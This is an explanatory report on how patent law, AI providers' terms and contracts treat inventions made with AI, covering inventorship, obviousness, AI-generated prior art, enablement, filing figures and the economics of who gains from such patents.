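OpenAI sells a family of models for biology and drug research called GPT-Rosalind. Its guide, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, has no separate rule on who owns discoveries, so that depends on the customer's main agreement with OpenAI. Under the guide, organisations must apply for access and may use the models only for internal work by approved staff, not in products for their own customers. American university labs can apply for a separate academic plan, but it does not automatically include the data protections that large business customers get, so a lab should check the plan's terms before entering an unpublished structure.

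Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) offers academic and non-profit labs free or discounted seats. The head of the lab signs up and can add lab members. Anthropic's Commercial Terms, including their rules on ownership and training, apply even to free seats. Companies and contract research organisations cannot join.

Under the plan described in Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, biologists and chemists get Opus-class models rather than the company's most capable ones, because the stronger Fable models block professional biology and drug-development queries that could also help someone cause harm. A separate programme with the US government had enrolled its first life scientists to use the Mythos class. Special access can come with extra conditions, and for some models Anthropic may keep and review what customers type, even if it had agreed not to store it. This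 matters to a company that is trying to keep an invention secret, although it does not make Anthropic an owner of the invention.

The terms of a research tool can also prohibit commercial use. AlphaFold Server, Google DeepMind's free service for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules, allowed only non-commercial use when it launched in 2024. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2025), since replaced by a newer version, barred commercial or production use of preview products without written permission. A company that ignored such a rule would risk a claim for breach of contract, but its chemist would still be the inventor if she had contributed enough to the invention.

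### Royalties on customers' discoveries

In January 2026 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the company could earn money from what its customers discover. The Information reported that at a panel in Davos she gave the example of taking a "license to the drug that is discovered" with OpenAI's technology. She also wrote in a company blog post that licensing, agreements based on intellectual property, and prices tied to results would let OpenAI share in the value its models create.

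Some readers took this to mean that OpenAI would claim a share of any user's invention, but its executive Kevin Weil denied it. In The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*, he says large organisations had shown interest in such partnerships, but OpenAI was not doing this at the time. Any future arrangement would be a bespoke agreement with a company and would not affect individual users.

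On 3 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might pay the cost of running its models for a drug company and "get some royalty" from the discoveries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). He said OpenAI had no such partnerships. The next day, Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, predicted that biotech companies would not accept the trade.

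Customers have an obvious reason to refuse a royalty, since on a successful drug it could cost far more than the computing did, and a competing AI company may ask only for a fee. But a small company with a promising target and little cash might accept. OpenAI would share the risk of failure, as an investor does, and would not need to be an inventor or an owner. The contract could require a royalty even on an unpatented drug.

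OpenAI has since made more agreements with drug companies, including Novo Nordisk. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development* lists earlier partners including Moderna and Sanofi. No report by early December 2026 appears to show that OpenAI had obtained a royalty from any of these companies. Its November 2026 service terms contain no claim to customers' discoveries. OpenAI therefore does not appear to have adopted the idea it proposed publicly.

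Anthropic has chosen to look for drugs itself. R&D World reports that Anthropic paid roughly $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, an eight-person start-up, and announced its own research programme on neglected diseases. If its employees invent a drug, Anthropic can own the patent like any other employer. Drug companies might then wonder whether Anthropic's ban on using Claude to build "a competing product or service" covers their medicines. The ban most likely means products that compete with Claude, since its examples are training competing AI models and reselling the service, but it does not specify what the product must compete with.

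### Drug-discovery partnerships

Specialised AI companies have long taken milestone payments and royalties from drugmakers. The figures below come from the companies' own announcements. Isomorphic Labs is a sister company of Google DeepMind, and Exscientia was a British AI drug-design company that has since merged with Recursion.

| Partners and date | Paid at the start | Possible milestone payments | Royalties on sales |
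|---|---|---|---|
| Sanofi and Exscientia, January 2022 | $100 million | Up to $5.2 billion | High single digits to mid-teens, in per cent |
| Eli Lilly and Isomorphic Labs, January 2024 | $45 million | Up to $1.7 billion | Up to low double digits, in per cent |
| Novartis and Isomorphic Labs, January 2024 | $37.5 million | Up to $1.2 billion | Yes, rate not announced |

The starting payment is only about 2 to 3 per cent of the headline total in each case. The AI company receives the rest only if drugs pass tests, win approval or sell well, and most candidates fail. Exscientia was to design molecules until one was ready for development. Sanofi would then test, manufacture and sell the drugs, so it needed either to own the patents or to have a licence to them. Companies usually keep the detailed ownership clauses confidential.

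These deals differ from Altman's proposal because the AI company's own scientists help design the drug. Those scientists may be inventors, in which case their employer has patent rights to sell or license. A company that only provides access to a general model normally has no such rights, so it has to persuade the customer to give up part of the income in return for cheaper computing.

### A university chemist with a company grant

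Suppose a chemist at an American university has a research grant from a drug company, and her lab uses Claude under Anthropic's plan for scientists. Claude proposes a molecule, and she replaces a group of atoms that would have made it useless as a drug. Nobody else contributes. She is very probably an inventor, and the contracts then work as follows.

1. The right to the patent arises in the chemist.
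2. Her employment agreement states that she "hereby assigns" future inventions to the university, so the right passes to it at once and the university avoids the gap that cost Stanford its case.
3. Under the Commercial Terms, Anthropic gives its customer any rights it has in the output. It probably has none in the molecule.
4. The grant agreement leaves ownership with the university and gives the company six months to negotiate an exclusive licence. The company takes one.

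The university therefore ends up owning the patent, the company controls the drug commercially while the licence lasts, and the chemist receives a share of the licence income if the university's policy provides for one. A different grant agreement could have required the university to assign the patent to the company.

The third step may depend on whether the chemist had authority to accept Anthropic's terms for the university. Anthropic requires that authority, and many universities do not let professors sign contracts on their behalf. Without it, the university might not be Anthropic's customer. This would hardly affect the patent, because title to it comes from the chemist and not from Anthropic. It could matter more if the university later wanted to enforce Anthropic's duty to keep her data confidential.

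Universities also set rules for using AI services. UC Davis' *UC Terms of Use for OpenAI Services* provides that using the service does not reduce the University of California's rights in data. CU Boulder bars highly sensitive research data from its ChatGPT service for now. If the chemist used a personal account instead, the university would still own her invention under the employment agreement, but the provider might train its models on her unpublished molecule unless she had opted out. She might also break a promise to keep the company's data secret.

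The company could instead let her use its own business account. As between the company and the AI provider, the company would then own the outputs, but that would not override the university's right to her invention. The company would also control the record of her prompts, which the university might need if it and the company later disagreed about who invented what.

The result changes more if one of the company's scientists suggested the crucial alteration and the chemist contributed another essential part. Both would be inventors, and the scientist's share would go to the company under his employment contract. As a co-owner in the United States, the company could make and sell the drug without getting a licence from the university or paying it anything, unless the grant agreement provided otherwise. If the federal government had funded part of the work, it would normally receive a free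 licence to use the invention for its own purposes, and the university would have to share its royalties with the chemist.

If the chemist had only named the protein and accepted the model's first molecule, a court might find that there was no inventor. The employment agreement would then have transferred nothing to the university, and the company would have paid for a licence to an invalid patent. The company could protect itself by agreeing with the university that its payments would fall or stop if a court invalidated the patent.

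## Inventive step, prior art and disclosure when AI is in common use

Contracts can divide ownership of a patent only if one is granted. Even if a chemist qualifies as the inventor of a molecule, an examiner will refuse her application if the molecule was obvious, if somebody had already published it, or if she has not explained how to make and use it. Since applicants can usually satisfy the inventorship rule formally, these three requirements will probably affect how many AI inventions people can patent more than that rule does.

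Inventive step, prior art and disclosure all depend on what the skilled person, a hypothetical practitioner in the field, knows and can do. Chemists now have capable AI models, but the law has not settled whether the skilled person is assumed to have them too.

### How examiners judge obviousness

American examiners and courts follow *Graham v. John Deere* (1966). They establish what the prior art contains, how the claimed invention differs from it and how skilled an ordinary worker in the field is. They also consider outside evidence, such as other people's failure to solve the same problem. Then they decide whether the ordinary worker would have found the invention obvious before the filing date. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the US Supreme Court described this worker as "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton".

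The level of skill can decide a case. In *Mobil Oil v. Amoco Chemicals*, a dispute over catalysts for refining petroleum, Mobil's expert said the skilled person would have a bachelor's degree and two or three years' experience, while Amoco's expert said they would have a doctorate. The lower level favored Mobil, which was defending its patents, because fewer inventions are obvious to a person who knows less. The court settled on a master's degree.

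The EPO uses the problem-solution approach. The examiner picks the closest earlier document, identifies what the invention adds to it, and works out what technical problem the addition solves. The examiner then asks whether the skilled person, faced with that problem, would have arrived at the claimed solution.

Using AI does not by itself make an invention obvious. Under the US Patent Act, how someone made an invention does not affect whether it is patentable. The EPO board that rejected Thaler's forms in February 2026 also accepted that an AI-generated invention can involve an inventive step, in a passage that Just Patent Law reproduces.

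Inventive step may depend on what other people could have done with AI. Suppose a chemist names a protein and a widely available model proposes a molecule that blocks it. The molecule looks inventive if the skilled person is assumed to work unaided, because they might never have found it. But if the skilled person has the same model and would routinely ask it the same question, they would get the same molecule. A chemist who passed a generous inventorship test could therefore still lose her patent for lack of inventive step.

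### Abbott's argument that everything becomes obvious

Thaler's lawyer Ryan Abbott, in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019), proposed changing the obviousness standard in stages. Courts would first count the technology that active workers use among the factors that determine ordinary skill. Once AI systems were the standard means of research in a field, the skilled person would become such a system, and an invention would be obvious if a standard machine could reproduce it easily enough. The patent office would make applicants declare when a machine had done an inventor's work, so that it could tell when a field had reached that point.

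Abbott applies this to the facts of the Mobil case. In the first stage, petroleum chemists have a computer that holds data on every catalyst used in any field and can test variations on a design. A catalyst closely related to one used for making ammonia might then be obvious, because chemists could find it without knowing about ammonia. About ten years later, chemists normally give an AI system some data and a list of desired properties and ask it for a new catalyst. The catalysts it routinely produces would no longer deserve patents.

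Patents would then go to people with unusual insights, to developers whose systems outperformed the standard ones or, most likely in Abbott's view, to those with data that others lacked. As the standard systems improved, even these inventions might become obvious. Abbott does not regard this as a disaster, because if ordinary workers can invent routinely, the public has less reason to accept monopolies as a way to encourage invention.

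The reasoning is persuasive when finding the invention is the main expense. It is weaker for medicines, because using AI to find a molecule quickly does not reduce the cost of a large clinical trial. Abbott replies that other mechanisms could fund bringing inventions to market. Regulatory exclusivity already does this for drugs, but most other products have no equivalent.

In *Flash of Inspiration*, Perritt (2026) expects patents to survive because AI can imitate methodical experimentation but not sudden insight, which he associates with Thomas Edison and Nikola Tesla respectively. American courts once required a "flash of creative genius" from inventors, but Congress abandoned that test in 1952 after complaints that it was vague and depended on the inventor's state of mind. Perritt is predicting which inventions will remain non-obvious, not proposing to restore that test. But his prediction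 assumes that AI cannot go beyond familiar patterns, which is hard to believe now that AI models have settled mathematical questions open for decades.

### Which model, and on what date?

Specifying the skilled person's AI model is harder than specifying their education. Gierse, Buchheim and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach*, consider what would happen if the parties to a dispute at the EPO ran experiments on old language models. The model would have to have been public before the filing date, and it should not have been trained on later documents. Anyone can download and keep an open model such as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, but a court may be unable to query a commercial service as it stood three years earlier.

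Even with the right model, hindsight is a risk. Somebody who has seen the invention formulates the problem that the examiner puts to the skilled person, so the old model may be answering a question that nobody was asking at the time. The EPO already reduces this risk by forbidding examiners to word the problem in a way that points to the solution. But asking the right question can be much of the achievement, and a correct answer from the model does not prove that a chemist would have asked the question.

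Models also give different answers to the same prompt, depending on their settings and chance. Gierse and colleagues ask how many runs an opponent would need, and whether one matching answer would be enough. One match probably should not be enough, because if the claimed molecule appears once among 1,000 candidates and nothing distinguishes it, a chemist reading the list still doesn't know which one works. Abbott accepts that his test would need limits, because a semi-random generator with unlimited time would eventually reproduce almost anything. For a catalyst, he suggests giving the machine all public data and one day.

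Abbott worries that judging obviousness by only the most popular AI model would be unfair to its users, because that model would be especially likely to reproduce its own inventions. If two models are in common use, he would refuse a patent only when the invention is obvious to both.

Researchers would still have unequal access to AI. If the law assumed that everyone had the strongest model, a university laboratory could lose a patent because of a system it was not allowed to use. If it assumed an ordinary model, a company with a better one could patent results that took it almost no effort. Private data already creates a similar gap. A health insurer with records on millions of people might use AI to find new uses for old drugs, and those uses could remain non-obvious because nobody outside the company had the records.

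Abbott hoped that asking whether a machine could reproduce an invention would make decisions more predictable. The patent-law blog Written Description (2018) questioned whether the test would clearly bring this benefit or the higher standard he also promised. Arguments about prompts, settings and archived models could easily be as unpredictable as today's arguments about degrees.

### What the patent offices have said

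The US, European and Japanese patent offices do not appear to have adopted Abbott's standard. The USPTO's *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (30 April 2024) asked whether the "person" in the test must be human, and how examiners could determine which AI tools were in common use. In earlier consultations, some respondents thought AI would not affect the test because a machine is not a person, while others wanted AI contributions to count as obvious automatically.

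A USPTO (2024) notice then announced a public listening session for 25 July. No guidance on the AI-equipped skilled person or on AI-generated prior art appears to have followed by early December 2026. American judges may not need any, because the factors they already use to determine ordinary skill include the sophistication of the technology and the speed of innovation. A party could therefore bring evidence that everyone in the field uses a particular model.

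Two EPO appeal boards have refused to treat ChatGPT as a stand-in for the skilled person. IPPT's *ChatGPT cannot be considered representative of the skilled person* reports an April 2025 decision in which the board objected that the user does not know the training data and that answers can depend heavily on how the user words the question. GJE's *AI chatbot output as evidence at the EPO* explains that the parties had used the chatbot to show what certain words in a claim meant. The rulings therefore do not decide whether a skilled person would use a model to solve a technical problem.

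According to Gierse and colleagues, the prevailing view in autumn 2025 was that the EPO's skilled person did not yet routinely use generative AI. The EPO introduced new examination guidelines in April 2026, but the AI additions that Mathys & Squire (2026) describe concern the office's own use of AI tools.

Japan has not settled how AI affects inventive step either. In *Japan's AI inventorship bar leaves inventive step issues unsettled*, Sekiguchi (2025) expected the skilled-person standard to determine how much human ingenuity still counts. In the study for Japan's patent office, Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting reported its legal experts' concern that, as AI changes what a skilled person can do, an examiner who does not know which system the applicant used may judge the invention against the wrong level of skill.

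### Prior art written by machines

People can also use AI to prevent patents by publishing ideas before anyone applies for them. By 2014 a company in Cannes called Cloem was using software to rewrite its clients' patent claims, replacing words with synonyms or with broader or narrower terms. A client could publish the variants so that competitors could not patent small changes to its invention. Cloem seems to have closed since. In 2016 the artist Alexander Reben launched All Prior Art, which recombined text from American patents and published the results for anyone to use. Most of the results were nonsense, but a current model could produce far more plausible text.

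In the United States, a document published online counts as prior art only if an interested skilled person could find it with reasonable diligence. A database of molecules that chemists can search by structure would probably qualify, even if no human had read most of the entries, but a billion unindexed paragraphs on an obscure server might not. The USPTO asked in 2024 whether the volume of AI-generated text could make relevant documents too hard to find, and it has not announced an answer.

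Like any defensive publication, the text must also be detailed enough for a skilled person to carry out what it describes. The EPO applies this requirement when it judges both novelty and inventive step. In the United States, however, a document can help to show that a later invention was obvious even if what it describes does not work. An AI-written outline of a device that would not work is therefore a greater threat to a US application than to a European one.

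Chemical lists are especially effective as prior art. In *In re Gleave* (2009), the Federal Circuit held that a publication listing more than 1,400 short DNA sequences, which included every 15-letter stretch of a gene, defeated a later claim covering some of them. The publication had not shown that the sequences would be useful, but it was enough that a skilled person could make them. Someone who used a model to generate ten million molecules, and published them with a workable method for making each, could defeat later claims on a much larger scale.

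A drug company that later discovered what one of those molecules did could still seek a patent on using it to treat a disease. But it could no longer patent the molecule itself, and that patent is usually worth more because it covers every use.

Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting found no statute, guideline or case on AI-generated prior art in Japan, the United States, Germany, China or South Korea, or at the EPO. None of the 11 organisations it interviewed, or its five legal experts, wanted to exclude a document just because AI had produced it. But many of the organisations worried that false or unworkable text would lead examiners to refuse good applications, and that searches would cost more. Some chemical and drug companies thought that a compound merely recorded in a database should not count as prior art. Their concern is reasonable, because an engineer can often tell from a document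 whether a machine would work, while a chemist may need laboratory tests to tell whether a compound would.

Mass publication mainly helps companies that want to sell products without needing a patent holder's permission, such as makers of generic drugs. It can also help an established manufacturer that already has a patent and wants to stop others from patenting improvements. Companies that must spend heavily on testing an idea after a machine has published it are the most likely to lose. An untested molecule that is freely published could therefore go undeveloped.

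### Claims to molecules that a model predicted

Even if the molecule is new and inventive, the applicant still has to disclose it properly. American law requires enough detail for a skilled person to make and use the invention without undue experimentation. It also requires a written description showing that the inventor had what the patent claims. For a single molecule, the structure, a method of making it and credible evidence of a use are usually enough. But companies often want to claim a whole class of molecules, so that a competitor cannot avoid the patent by changing one atom.

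The US Supreme Court made this harder in *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), a case about antibodies that lower cholesterol by blocking a protein called PCSK9. Amgen had given the exact sequences of 26 antibodies, but it claimed every antibody that attached to certain places on the protein and blocked it. To find the rest, scientists could either generate a range of antibodies and test them, or alter the known ones and test the results.

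The justices unanimously held the claims invalid because both methods left other scientists to find the antibodies by trial and error. The court summed up the rule as "the more one claims, the more one must enable." A patent may still require readers to do a reasonable amount of testing.

Suppose a model predicts that 5,000 molecules will block a protein, and a company makes and tests 20 of them. It can probably claim the 20. To claim every molecule that blocks the protein, it would need to give readers more than a list, such as a structural feature that reliably makes the molecules work. It might argue that the model itself is enough. If the application included the model, readers would have little testing left to do if nine out of ten predictions proved correct, but they would be in the same position as Amgen's readers if only one in twenty did. The company would also have to publish the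 model, which it might prefer to keep secret.

An applicant might instead argue that skilled people could use their own AI models to fill the gaps. The USPTO asked about this in 2024 too. The argument is risky because a skilled person with such a capable model would also find more inventions obvious. The applicant could still argue that the invention was not obvious without strictly contradicting themselves, because a reader of the patent has its instructions and the skilled person in the obviousness test does not. But if the applicant says that any chemist's software could work out the other 4,980 molecules, a competitor is likely to argue that it could also have found the first 20.

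The strict rule in *Amgen* applies to patents, not to publications that opponents cite against them. In *Agilent v. Synthego* (2025), the Federal Circuit rejected an attempt to apply it to an earlier document about chemically modified guide molecules for gene editing. A list of untested molecules can therefore prevent others from patenting those molecules even if it discloses far too little to support a broad patent.

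#### Predictions without experiments

An American patent application may contain predicted results as long as the applicant does not present them as completed experiments, but those results may not be enough to support a patent. In a 2009 case about galantamine, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, the Federal Circuit upheld a ruling that a patent was invalid because the application had offered a hypothesis and proposed tests without showing that the treatment would work. A well-validated model provides better evidence than a hypothesis, but a company relying on one would need to show the model's record on similar molecules.

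In a 2019 worked example from Japan's patent office, an applicant claims a fast-setting adhesive after using a trained model to predict its properties, without making and testing it. The office would refuse the claim because the applicant had not verified the model's accuracy, and because people in the field did not generally accept such predictions as a substitute for experiments. The second reason could weaken as models improve.

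The EPO's highest board took a more general approach in G 2/21 (2023), which did not involve AI. An applicant can use later experiments to prove an effect if a skilled person reading the original application would have understood that effect to be part of its teaching. For a medical use, the application itself must normally make the effect credible. A company that filed on the day its model produced a list, with no other support, would take a considerable risk.

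As of early December 2026, no court appears to have applied these rules to molecules predicted by a modern AI model. None of the six patent systems in the Japanese study requires applicants to disclose that they used AI, and most of the organisations interviewed opposed such a duty. They doubted that a patent office could enforce it, since an applicant's patent department may not know what its own researchers did. A few thought patent offices might eventually need to know the model and prompts used when AI had created the main part of an invention.

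### Filing volumes and the examiners' work

Patents on AI are multiplying, but they are easy to confuse with patents on inventions made with AI. A Japanese government classification separates new AI methods, applications of AI such as self-driving cars, products such as drugs that are developed with AI's help, and inventions that AI generates autonomously. The large published figures mostly cover the first two categories.

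IFI Claims' *Inventing AI* (2026) counts patent applications for AI technology, and Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) reports IFI Claims' figures for grants. Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026) gives WIPO's totals for generative AI, counted in patent families (groups of applications for the same invention in different countries).

| What the source counted | Figure | Source |
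|---|---|---|
| AI technology applications worldwide, 2025 | 209,518 | IFI Claims |
| AI technology patents granted worldwide, 2025 | 107,279, up 83 per cent in three years | Axios |
| Generative AI patent families, 2024 | About 18,862 | Foley & Lardner |
| Generative AI patent families, 2025 | 37,808 | Foley & Lardner |

WIPO's *Patent trends update in GenAI* (2026) attributes over 43,000 of the families from those two years to inventors based in China and reports that about 14,100 families in 2025 concerned large language models. Few of these figures measure how inventors work. IFI Claims identified generative and agentic AI patents by keywords and technical classes, which describe the invention rather than how somebody made it. A drug designed by a model would normally be classified as a drug, and people could invent a new chatbot without any help from AI.

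IFI Claims' *IFI spring newsletter 2026* (2026) reports that US patent applications fell 9 per cent after a record year in 2024, and that fewer patents were granted in 2025 as well. This is evidence that AI is not yet flooding the patent system with inventions of every kind, which should raise total applications. But the evidence may be out of date. Most applications stay secret for 18 months, so a count of published applications would largely miss what companies filed with the much stronger models of 2026.

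AI is making patent applications easier to write. According to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, current and former lawyers for Google and Meta told a conference that experienced attorneys often preferred AI drafts in blind tests. Perritt cites a US patent from September 2025 whose application was largely drafted by AI. Neither source gives the number of AI-drafted applications, and no patent office appears to publish it. Even a reliable count would not measure AI inventions, because a human may have devised everything in an AI-drafted application.

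Faster drafting could still overload examiners, who have to search the prior art and write a reasoned decision for each application, however quickly it was written. Patent offices are also using AI for some of this work. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026) describes a pilot that since October 2025 has given applicants AI-generated search results before an examiner takes up the case. An applicant who sees early that the invention is old can narrow the claims or give up, which saves the examiner time. But applicants can also use AI to rewrite the claims around whatever the search found, which gives the examiner a new version to read.

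## Who gains, and whether the rules concentrate power

A patent lets its owner charge higher prices than competition would allow. The public accepts this because, in theory, nobody would otherwise have paid for the research. AI makes some research much cheaper, so patents may now cost buyers more than they are worth, and the companies with the best models may collect more and more patents.

### A market with and without a patent

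Suppose each unit of a new product costs 20 to make, and buyers want 100 − P units at a price of P. The company that invented the product holds a patent on it for as long as anyone wants it. The company's profit is (P − 20) × (100 − P), which is highest at a price of 60. At that price it sells 40 units and earns 40 on each, or 1,600 in all.

Buyers gain too. They would have paid between 60 and nearly 100, so at a price of 60 they gain 20 on average and 800 in total. If anyone could make the product, competition would bring the price down to 20, and buyers would gain 3,200 on 80 units. The patent therefore costs buyers 2,400. The company receives 1,600 of this, and nobody receives the other 800, because people who would have paid between 20 and 60 don't buy the product.

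That is still a good bargain if the research was expensive. Suppose the research cost 1,500 and, without a patent, the company could earn only 300 before copies arrived, so it would not do the research. With the patent, the company makes 100 after research costs and buyers gain 800, which is better than having no product.

Now suppose AI cuts the research cost to 100. The 300 from selling first is enough to pay for it.

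| | Research costs 1,500, patent | Research costs 1,500, no patent | Research costs 100, patent | Research costs 100, no patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company invent the product? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Company's profit after research | 100 | 0 | 1,500 | 200 |
| Buyers' gain | 800 | 0 | 800 | 2,750 |
| Total gain | 900 | 0 | 2,300 | 2,950 |

The 2,750 figure is based on the company earning its 300 by being the only seller for a while. A monopoly over the product's whole life would earn 1,600, so earning 300 takes about 19 per cent of that life. Buyers pay the competitive price for the rest of it.

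If the patent stays the same, buyers get none of the saving on research. The most profitable price is 60 whatever the research cost, so the company keeps the whole 1,400. Christopher Garrison raises this possibility for medicines in *Pharmaceutical patents and data exclusivity in an age of AI-driven drug discovery* (Medicines Law & Policy, 2025). Drug companies have argued for decades that rising research costs justify stronger protection. Garrison writes that, by the same argument, protection should shrink if AI reduces those costs, and he asks whether the industry could otherwise look forward to "turbo-charging its profitability".

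The economist William Nordhaus studied how long a patent should last, given that monopoly prices harm buyers but also encourage research. *Market Dynamics, Governance and Open Research Metadata in the AI Era* (2026) calls his framework still foundational. In one example, a company that spends 1,500 on research must be the only seller for 94 per cent of the product's life to recover its money. A company that spends 100 needs only 6 per cent, and its natural head start already gives it 19 per cent without a patent. The patent determines whether a company recovers its money only when research costs between 300 and 1,600.

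### Trials, failures and rival products

The example leaves out the cost of testing. Suppose the product is a drug that needs clinical trials costing 1,200, and that makers of copies can rely on the results. AI found the molecule for 100, but the company's total costs are now 1,300, and the profit from selling first no longer covers them. The company again needs a patent, or a period of regulatory exclusivity long enough to recover its costs.

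Real drugs resemble this second version. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that the cost of producing a scientific idea is approaching zero while the cost of testing it is not. It cites an estimate of $2.6 billion to bring a new drug to market, including the cost of capital, and research showing that the inflation-adjusted cost has doubled about every nine years. AI could even make trials harder by producing treatments tailored to small groups of patients, which would leave each trial with fewer people to recruit from.

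A company must also recover the cost of its failed attempts. *The Reliability Response to Patent Law's AI Challenges* (Rai, 2025) gives a historical failure rate of 90 per cent for compounds that enter clinical trials. If each attempt in the example cost 100 and one in ten worked, a successful product would cost 1,000, and the company would again need a patent.

Rai, a law professor at Duke University, argues that the case for patents depends on how much more it costs to invent something than to copy it. If that ratio fell dramatically in every field, it would undermine the basic reason for having patents, but she does not expect this in the near term. The argument for weaker protection is therefore strongest where a computer or a short experiment can check the answer and weakest for medicines, so a single patent term for all fields is a poor fit.

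The example also has only one product. If AI finds five different molecules that treat the same disease, five companies can each own a patent and still have to compete on price. Cheap discovery could therefore help buyers without any change in the law, as long as the first company has not claimed all five.

### How companies share patent profits with workers

The company's 1,600 goes to its owners and its workers. The best evidence on how they divide it comes from Kline, Petkova and colleagues (2019). *Who Profits from Patents?* linked US patent applications from about 2001 to 2011 with the tax records of companies and workers. It studied companies applying for their first patent, half of which had 17 workers or fewer. It compared companies whose applications the patent office initially allowed with companies whose applications it initially rejected. Within the same technology and year, the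 two groups performed similarly before the decision, so the patent probably caused the later differences.

For the 20% of patent applications that the researchers predicted would be most valuable, an initial allowance raised the company's surplus (profits and wages together) by about $12,400 per worker per year. Workers received about $3,700 of that in wages, or roughly 30 cents of each extra dollar. Less valuable patents had no detectable effect on profits or pay.

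The workers shared this money unequally. People who had been at the company since the year of the application gained about $7,800 a year, or 11 per cent, while starting pay for new employees did not change. Most of the increase went to people in the top half of the company's pay scale, and men gained more than women. Employees named as inventors gained more than others, but colleagues who had never invented anything also benefited.

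Kline and colleagues think companies paid more to keep experienced staff, and estimate that replacing one would cost about a year of a new employee's pay. If that is right, AI could reduce the workers' share. A laboratory that can replace a senior chemist with a model has less reason to pay her to stay, even if it still needs a chemist to name as inventor. Chemists have usually signed over their rights in advance, so the human-inventor rule gives them little to bargain with. But the study covered small companies before modern AI, and nobody appears to have repeated it for companies that rely on AI to invent.

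### Who holds patents on inventions made with AI

Nobody has a full count of patents on discoveries made with AI, because applicants do not have to say whether they used it. Rai examined patents on drugs that probably came from AI and found almost nothing in them about how the companies had used it. Steptoe's *An AI-Designed Drug Enters Phase III* notes that Insilico's two patents on an AI-designed drug name only human inventors.

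Researchers can instead start with companies that advertise their use of AI. Janet Freilich and Rai did this in a 2025 study in *Science*, which IPKat's *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?* (2025) describes. They searched more than 100 companies that presented themselves as AI drug developers and found 77 granted patents on drug compounds. They matched each patent with one of similar date from another company in the same size class that used the same law firm.

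| What the patent contained | AI drug companies | Matched companies |
|---|---|---|
| Any tests in living animals or people | 23% | 47% |
| Average number of compounds with such tests | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Tests of how the body absorbs and processes the drug, or of toxicity | 12% | 26% |
| A specific formulation of the drug | 1% | 14% |

The companies averaged less than one such patent each, so there was no sign that any of them was claiming drugs on a huge scale. China looks similar. *Structural characteristics and evolutionary trajectories of knowledge recombination* found that 58 of the 92 Chinese AI drug companies on an industry list held relevant patents. They had received 494 between 2011 and 2024, an average of eight or nine each.

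Both studies miss large drug companies that use AI in their own laboratories, because those companies do not call themselves AI companies. Freilich and Rai's comparison group may include several of them. The patents in both studies also predate the spread of large language models.

#### Patents on AI itself

Patents on AI technology are easier to count, and their ownership is more concentrated. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to recognise AI patents and applied it to US patents granted between 1976 and 2023. The share of AI patents held by the top 1 per cent of owners rose from the early 1990s to just over 50 per cent in the mid-2010s, with no similar change for other patents. But the share held by the ten largest owners has fallen since about 2016, because the leading group has grown. They found the same two trends in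 China, where universities and state-owned companies are also among the leading owners.

More recent filings are spread widely. According to IFI Claims, Samsung, Huawei and Google filed the most AI patent applications in 2025, with 2,162, 1,822 and 1,672 respectively. Together they filed under 3 per cent of the world total. Loeb & Loeb's *An Explosion of GenAI Patent Filings* (2026) reports that banks, telecoms companies and other large businesses now also file patents on generative AI.

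The companies best known for their AI models hold few patents. IFI Claims counted 35 applications by OpenAI in 2025 and 8 by Anthropic, and found no patents held by DeepSeek or xAI. Any advantage these companies have comes mainly from models, computers and staff. OpenAI has pledged to use its patents only defensively, but the pledge would not stop its customers or licensees from enforcing their own patents.

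### Studies of AI and research output

Concentration will matter more if AI greatly increases the number of useful discoveries. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* later accepted, is the largest study of the question and covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who do not, receive 4.84 times as many citations and become project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Their work also moves towards the subjects with the most data, so science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics.

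These figures compare users with non-users, so they do not show that giving an average scientist an AI tool would triple her output. Ambitious scientists at well-funded laboratories may be both more productive and quicker to adopt new tools. The narrowing is more clearly relevant to who gains. If AI works best where data is plentiful, companies that control large private datasets have an advantage that rivals cannot remove by buying access to a better model.

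*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more encouraging. It finds that papers using AI tend to be more novel and receive more citations, although this depends heavily on how the researchers use AI. The two findings are compatible because papers can each be novel and still cover the same few subjects. Both findings concern papers, however, and a widely cited paper may contain nothing anyone could patent or sell.

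There is less evidence on patented drugs. Freilich and Rai's preliminary paper, *Using Patents to Assess the Novelty of AI-Generated Drugs*, compared molecular structures and found that the average AI-generated drug was no more novel than the others. By March 2026, their *Patents on AI-Derived Drugs* reported "evidence of scientific progress" in such patents, along with new legal problems.

#### The paper that MIT disavowed

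The most striking numbers came from a paper that nobody should now rely on. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* in November 2024. It described the introduction of an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the paper claimed that teams with the tool discovered 44 per cent more materials, filed 39 per cent more patents and produced 17 per cent more product innovations.

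This seemed to be the evidence economists lacked, because it followed AI from the laboratory to patents and products inside a real company. The paper had not been peer reviewed but was already widely discussed. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists named in its acknowledgments, came to doubt it and took their concerns to the university.

On 16 May 2025, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked the preprint server to mark the paper as withdrawn and contacted the journal that was considering it. MIT did not publish the details of its review, citing student privacy. Acemoglu and Autor said people should not rely on the findings in academic or public discussion.

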